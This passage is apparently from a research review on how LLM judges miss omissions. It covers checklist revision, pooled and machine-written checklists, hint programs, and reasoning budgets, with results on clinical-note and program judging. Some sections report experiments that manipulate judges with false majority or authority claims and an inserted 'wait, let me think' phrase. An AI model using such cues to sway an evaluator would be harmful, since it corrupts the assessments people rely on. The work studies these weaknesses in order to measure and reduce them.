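The easiest fix is to test the checklist on an answer known to be good. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* did this with the program tests and discarded any set that rejected a known correct program. The share of correct programs rejected fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the test sets were kept.

Testing a checklist on good answers catches unnecessary demands but not missing items, since an empty checklist would pass every good answer. Finding missing items also requires answers known to be incomplete. Asgari and colleagues had 36 labelled reports that included both kinds, and revising the checklist once based on them raised the share of correct reports it passed from 5.6% to over 80%. When Opus wrote its own test reports instead, the judge's verdicts matched the ones Opus intended on at least 71 of 72, but the checklist still failed 94% of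 the real correct reports. Opus's test reports contained the same unnecessary content that the checklist required.

Expert items on a checklist need protection from later revision. Asgari and colleagues barred the reviewing models from deleting or rewriting any check that came from a person or from the labels, and rejected new checks that failed a correct report. With both rules, the checklist revised with labels still caught all the unforeseen omissions.

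An expert could also write an item about selection, which a judge can check without a source. For the seller with three passing tests, the item could be "Does the report say how many tests the seller ran and how it chose which to show?" A seller who ran ten tests and mentioned only three passes would fail, but one who ran only three would pass by saying so. The judge can't use the item to detect a lie or to decide how far to lower its estimate when a seller fails. Nobody appears to have tested such an item.

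### Merging several lists

Several checklists together should omit less than one alone. Two models from different companies wrote the checklists for WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model compares a checklist with other candidates for the same prompt and adds only criteria that fill a meaningful gap.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that ten pooled samples from one model contained at most 55% of the correct set, and that having the same model filter the pooled answers did not reliably beat a single attempt.

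Model-written checklists cover more when the model searches for items in several ways. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write checklists for reviewing company takeovers. The five approaches were to propose criteria freely, go through the contracts clause by clause, follow names and figures from one document to the next, start from stated facts, and add detail to existing criteria. On four new tasks, the merged list covered 87.6% of the items that senior professionals had written. New ways of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more items in the same ways added at most 1.5.

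The merged list was too long to use, so a program ranked the items and kept the top 60. These covered only 34.9% of the experts' items, although a different choice of 60 from the same list would have covered the full 87.6%. The ranking favoured items that resembled many others, which works against an important item that only one search found. Models may therefore find the missing item and still lose it when the list is shortened.

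These figures come from lists that one model wrote with the takeover documents to search, and a model decided which items matched. They are therefore weak evidence of how much lists from different models would add when there is only a question to work from.

### Hints from a separate program

For faults that experts already know, an ordinary program can supply the checklist items. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) studied judges that review programs in COBOL, an old business language. Experts found that many of the faults the judges missed were omissions, such as failing to check whether an operation had succeeded. The team then wrote a checker that recognises over 30 kinds of fault by their patterns in the code and adds short hints about them to the judge's prompt.

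On 100 new programs with deliberate errors, four judges found 45% to 53% of the issues without hints and 63% to 94.4% with them. Much of this gain comes from how the total number of issues was calculated. The true number was unknown, so the team counted every issue that either the checker or the unaided judge had found. The checker must therefore have found the 47% to 55% that the judge missed on its own. The hints listed those issues in the prompt, so a judge could score about half by copying them.

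The hints may also have narrowed the judges' attention. With hints, judges reported only 45% to 70% of the issues they had found without them. Some of that loss could be ordinary variation between runs, which the experiment did not measure.

Every test program contained errors, so the experiment could not measure the false-alarm rate or whether hints help a judge tell a flawed program from a sound one. The checker would also miss any kind of omission that the experts had not already seen.

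## Judges that reason at length

A judge without a checklist might still write its own if it can reason at length. Reasoning models can write thousands of words of thought before their visible answer, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. A judge asked for a short critique writes only a few sentences before its verdict, so it has little chance to go back for something it missed.

Reasoning models also differ in their training. An ordinary model gives reasons because the prompt asks for them, while developers train a reasoning model to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes out its thoughts and an answer, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes the kinds of thinking that led to correct answers more likely. Users can often set the reasoning budget, so a tester can give one model the same prompt with and without reasoning.

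Researchers have trained judges the same way, rewarding them for preferring the better of two answers. *JudgeLRM* (2025) was an early attempt with small models. *J4R* (2025) reports that its judges did better than judges trained to imitate worked examples. *J1* (2025) used machine-generated pairs of answers, and its judges learned to set out criteria, write a reference answer, recheck their conclusions and compare the two answers. A reference answer could help a judge notice omissions if it contains what the judged answer lacks. *J4R* reports that on hard examples, judges trained this way still guess, reversing their choice when the two answers swap places. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to run code while they reason, and they beat strong reasoning judges by up to 7.7%.

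### Reasoning and other biases

The clearest case for reasoning judges comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, and switched reasoning on and off while keeping the prompt the same. They also tried other kinds of help without reasoning. These are the averages for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, over the benchmark's four categories:

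| What the judge had | Accuracy | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| A rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Jayarao and colleagues stress that reasoning used much less compute than worked examples, but worked examples used the most compute of the alternatives. A rubric or a reference answer improved accuracy about half as much as reasoning and used less compute. On safety questions, the rubric was more accurate than reasoning, at 95.3% compared with 87.7%. Reasoning also did little for the smallest model on the hardest conversations, raising its accuracy from 44.5% to 46.6%, still below chance.

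The same experiment tested six biases, none of them omission, by making an irrelevant change and checking whether the verdict changed. The changes were swapping the order of the answers, claiming that most people preferred one of them, labeling an answer with its author's name, labeling it with the author's social group, inserting a random remark, and padding the worse answer. Reasoning made the verdicts more consistent on average for all six. For swapped order, consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%.

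Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a gloomier conclusion five months earlier. They tested majority opinion, appeals to authority, position and distraction, but again not omission, and concluded that reasoning models remain vulnerable. Two of their reasoning models have close relatives that don't reason, which allows a fairer comparison than the headline does. The table averages their published drops in accuracy over four datasets per column, in percentage points:

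| Judge | Reasons at length | Drop after a false claim about majority opinion, preference pairs | Drop after a false appeal to authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | No | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-70B, built from Llama 3.3 | Yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Reasoning reduced the harm in three of the four matched comparisons, so the disagreement with Jayarao and colleagues is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, was least affected by both kinds of pressure, so the choice of model mattered more than reasoning. The figures are also noisy, with R1-70B's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions at 37% in one experiment and 57% in another.

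Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that reasoning models prefer the later of two answers. On their preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second. But DeepSeek-V3 showed a stronger preference for the later answer, at about 55% and 89%. Placing a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers made the judges favour the later one, apparently because they took words that resemble reasoning as a sign that the second answer corrected the first.

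Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) present the broadest of these benchmarks, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It covers twelve biases: length, cited authority, attractive formatting, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, specific detail, majority opinion, the "let me think" phrase, position, gender and race. The score is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the experimenters add the bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2%, DeepSeek-R1 11.8% and o4-mini 12.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these low scores to reasoning.

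Yet Kimi-K2, which they class as a non-reasoning model, scored 12.4%, and the position test accounts for much of that score. Without that test, Kimi-K2's weighted average is 10.8%, better than DeepSeek-R1's 12.3% and o4-mini's 12.7%. The position test only moves the better answer from first place to second, so it cannot detect the preference for later answers that Wang, Lou and colleagues observed.

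Zhou and colleagues' twelve biases don't include omission because they count something as a bias only if it is irrelevant to the quality of the answer. They class a failure to notice faulty content as an error instead. Leaving out a penicillin allergy makes a note worse, so a judge that overlooks the omission has made an error in their sense. A judge that resists irrelevant cues is not necessarily better at noticing relevant omissions.

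Deleting a fact shortens a note, so a judge biased toward longer texts will tend to prefer the complete version even when it misses the omission. If reasoning weakens that bias, the judge could score worse on a test made by deleting facts while noticing just as many omissions.

### What a reasoning budget adds on omissions

Fox and colleagues measured the effect on omissions directly. They took four prompts for judging a whole clinical note, left the wording untouched, and raised the reasoning setting from none to high. The limit on the judge's output rose with it, from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens. The table gives paired discrimination on the 131 omissions in the held-out pairs:

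| Prompt | No reasoning | High budget | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to score support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| The same, with a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Prompt found by automatic search | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

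The plain prompt improved by a useful amount with longer reasoning, and a medium reasoning budget produced part of that gain, reaching 0.641. The improvement came from better separation rather than a shifted threshold. The hand-written prompt showed no measurable gain, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest one. Its instructions and examples were all about omissions, so reasoning may have had less to add, or the examples may have fixed how the judge approached the task.

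None of the four prompts came close to the two-stage fact pipeline, which judged each fact separately and scored 0.786 without reasoning. A high reasoning budget closed just under half the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. Adding the fact list closed about 60% of it, at roughly three times the cost of the pipeline's checking stage.

Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content. Fox and colleagues conclude that it widened the gap between detecting these changes and detecting omissions, but the held-out set has only 20 pairs with added or altered content. In their results for the searched prompt on the full benchmark, which has 202 such pairs, reasoning raised discrimination from 0.861 to 0.978 on added and altered content and from 0.549 to 0.670 on omissions, so the gap stayed at about 0.31. It is safer to conclude only that reasoning did not narrow the gap.

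Changing the prompt did not help judges detect an omission when the note still fully restated the deleted fact elsewhere. Discrimination stayed between 0.495 and 0.546 across the four prompts.

### A prompt that needed the budget

An optimiser produced the searched prompt by repeatedly rewriting it after reading descriptions of the judge's mistakes, keeping the versions that scored better. The winning version told the judge to list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. But every trial ran without reasoning and under the 1,024-token limit, so the judge had no room to follow that instruction. Those trials alone would have made the search look unsuccessful.

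With a high budget, the judge gave nearly every intact note in the held-out set exactly 10 out of 10. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged any note that scored below 10. They ran the judge three times and took the majority verdict. The last column below applies the formula for yes/no judges to the two rates on the full benchmark:

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
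| Searched prompt, no reasoning | 23.0% | 21.9% | 0.51 |
| Searched prompt, high budget, flag below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.65 |
| Searched prompt, high budget, next stricter cut-off | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.57 |
| Fact pipeline, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.61 |

The searched prompt caught 58.9% of critical omissions, compared with 39.7% for the pipeline's rule, and unlike the pipeline, it remained excellent at finding added and altered content. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 74 of those 200 and 50 of the other 800, so 60% of its flags would be right, compared with 69% for the pipeline. The reasoning judge also returns only a number, so the clinician has to search the note again.

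Most of the omissions that the judge caught scored exactly 9, so a clinic that moved the cut-off by one point to reduce false alarms would lose more than half its detections. The published price of $0.046 appears to cover one call, while the rates above require three. Single runs detected slightly more omissions, 38.6% to 41.0%, with false alarms between 6.2% and 9.8%.

On the 261 notes from commercial scribes, the cut-off failed. The judge flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the reviewers had upheld no errors. Real notes leave out more than the benchmark's corrected notes do, so far fewer of them earned a perfect 10. Fox and colleagues then reset the cut-off on the real notes:

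| Judge on real notes | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Searched prompt, original cut-off | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Searched prompt, reset cut-off | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best simple judge, original cut-off | 29.9% | 9.8% |

With the new cut-off, the reasoning judge caught about two more of the 87 notes than the simple judge and raised about eight fewer false alarms on the other 174. This improvement is small, and the cut-off may work less well on notes that weren't used to set it. To use this method, a clinic would need its own collection of reliably complete notes, which are hard to find, as the clinicians' notes behind the benchmark show.

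### The second model family

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second judge model, complicates the picture. Fox and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, since it cannot run with none. With the plain prompt, it scored 0.668 on the held-out omissions, almost the same as the GPT-family judge at a high budget:

| Judge and prompt | Reasoning setting | Paired discrimination, held-out omissions |
|---|---|---|
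| GPT family, plain | None | 0.570 |
| GPT family, plain | High | 0.670 |
| GPT family, searched | High | 0.669 |
| Gemini, plain | Minimal | 0.668 |
| Gemini, searched | High | 0.659 |

Gemini may be better at noticing omissions, or a small amount of reasoning may provide most of the benefit. To find out, a tester could run the GPT-family judge at its lowest reasoning setting and Gemini at several.

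More reasoning does not always help. In the last two rows, Gemini put no more pairs in the right order with a high reasoning budget and an instruction to list facts than with a minimal budget and no such instruction. When Gemini did the checking, the pipeline's two versions still reached 0.798 and 0.824, so the limit near 0.67 seems specific to judges that give the whole note one score.

Gemini's plain prompt also yielded a cut-off at 10, the perfect score. On the full benchmark, flagging everything below 10 caught 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. The searched prompt's list-making instruction may therefore be unnecessary for getting intact notes to score 10. Running the GPT-family judge's plain prompt at a high budget would help test this, but Fox and colleagues did not do so.

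### Comparing texts and writing lists

On AbsenceBench, the test of finding deleted lines, Fu and colleagues ran two models with reasoning off and on. The scores are F1:

| Model | Poetry | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% → 72.7% | 91.4% → 96.0% | 35.7% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% → 87.3% | 85.2% → 95.4% | 26.2% → 30.9% |

Fu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 7.9%, or about five percentage points. To achieve it, the models wrote an average of 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the original document. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been reconstructing the original in their thoughts to find the gaps, which would amount to a line-by-line check.

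Reasoning did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 30.4% and Qwen3-235B 23.1% with reasoning, while GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3% without it. These scores are outdated, but newer judges can still overlook omissions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Asgari and colleagues' experiment, which did not compare reasoning settings.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, reasoning helped models more with listing items than with judging them one at a time. In the paper's word task, GPT-5.1's F1 without reasoning was 0.259 lower for listing the words that fit a rule than for judging each word. With a low reasoning budget, the gap shrank to 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.080 to 0.035. This is probably because a model that can reason first can apply the rule to each word in turn and then list the ones that passed.

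Writing tests for a computer program has no such rule to apply, and the results there were uneven:

| Model | Correct programs that its tests accept | F1 of its tests | F1 when it judges programs directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% → 78.7% | 0.650 → 0.864 | 0.924 → 0.960 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.7% → 31.6% | 0.558 → 0.477 | 0.867 → 0.918 |

GPT-5.1's decline could be due to chance, since the experiment used only 80 problems. Reasoning raised both models' scores for judging programs directly, so the difficulty was in working out what to require. A judge that writes its own checklist for a medical question has the same difficulty. A judge with a transcript has an easier task because the transcript contains every candidate fact, just as the word task supplied the candidates. But whether a complete note would record a fact is a much vaguer test than whether a word contains a double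 letter.

### Less neglect, or room for a list?

Reasoning may have produced these results by making a judge less likely to assume that a text is complete. Or it may leave that tendency unchanged and help only by giving the judge room to go through the source fact by fact.

The results with the searched prompt favour the second explanation, because the instruction to list facts did not help until the judge had room to follow it. The word task results also favour it, because reasoning closed the gap in cases where the model could check candidates one by one. If reasoning helps because the judge makes its own list, it should help less when a list is supplied. The gain from reasoning was smaller with the list (0.065) than without it (0.101), but the intervals overlap too much to rely on that difference.

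The main difficulty for this view is that the plain prompt never mentions a list, yet with a high budget it matched the searched prompt almost exactly. The judge may have listed the facts without being told to, or it may have found the gaps another way. A tester could look for lists in the judge's thoughts, where the provider shows them, and check whether the judge does better on notes for which it made a list. A stronger test would give the judge the same budget but tell it to assess the note section by section without listing the transcript's facts. If the gain remained, listing could not fully explain it.

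Whichever explanation is right, the judge still has to reduce its long reasoning to one score. The searched prompt's scores are almost a yes/no answer, with 10 for "nothing missing" and 9 for "something missing". Its two rates give an AUC of 0.65, and its paired discrimination, which uses the whole scale, is only slightly higher at 0.670. The evidence therefore favours spending money on separate checks before longer reasoning when the judge has the source.

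We can only guess whether these results extend to selected evidence, because none of the experiments varied how an interested party chose what the judge saw. Reasoning should help most when the prompt states the number of tests and the selection rule, because the judge can then use them in a calculation. If the prompt leaves them out, a judge that reasons longer can at most notice that they matter.

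An experimenter could test this by giving the same judge the seller example with reasoning off and on. If reasoning reduces selection neglect, it should lower the judge's estimate when the seller picked the three passes, but not when they were drawn at random.
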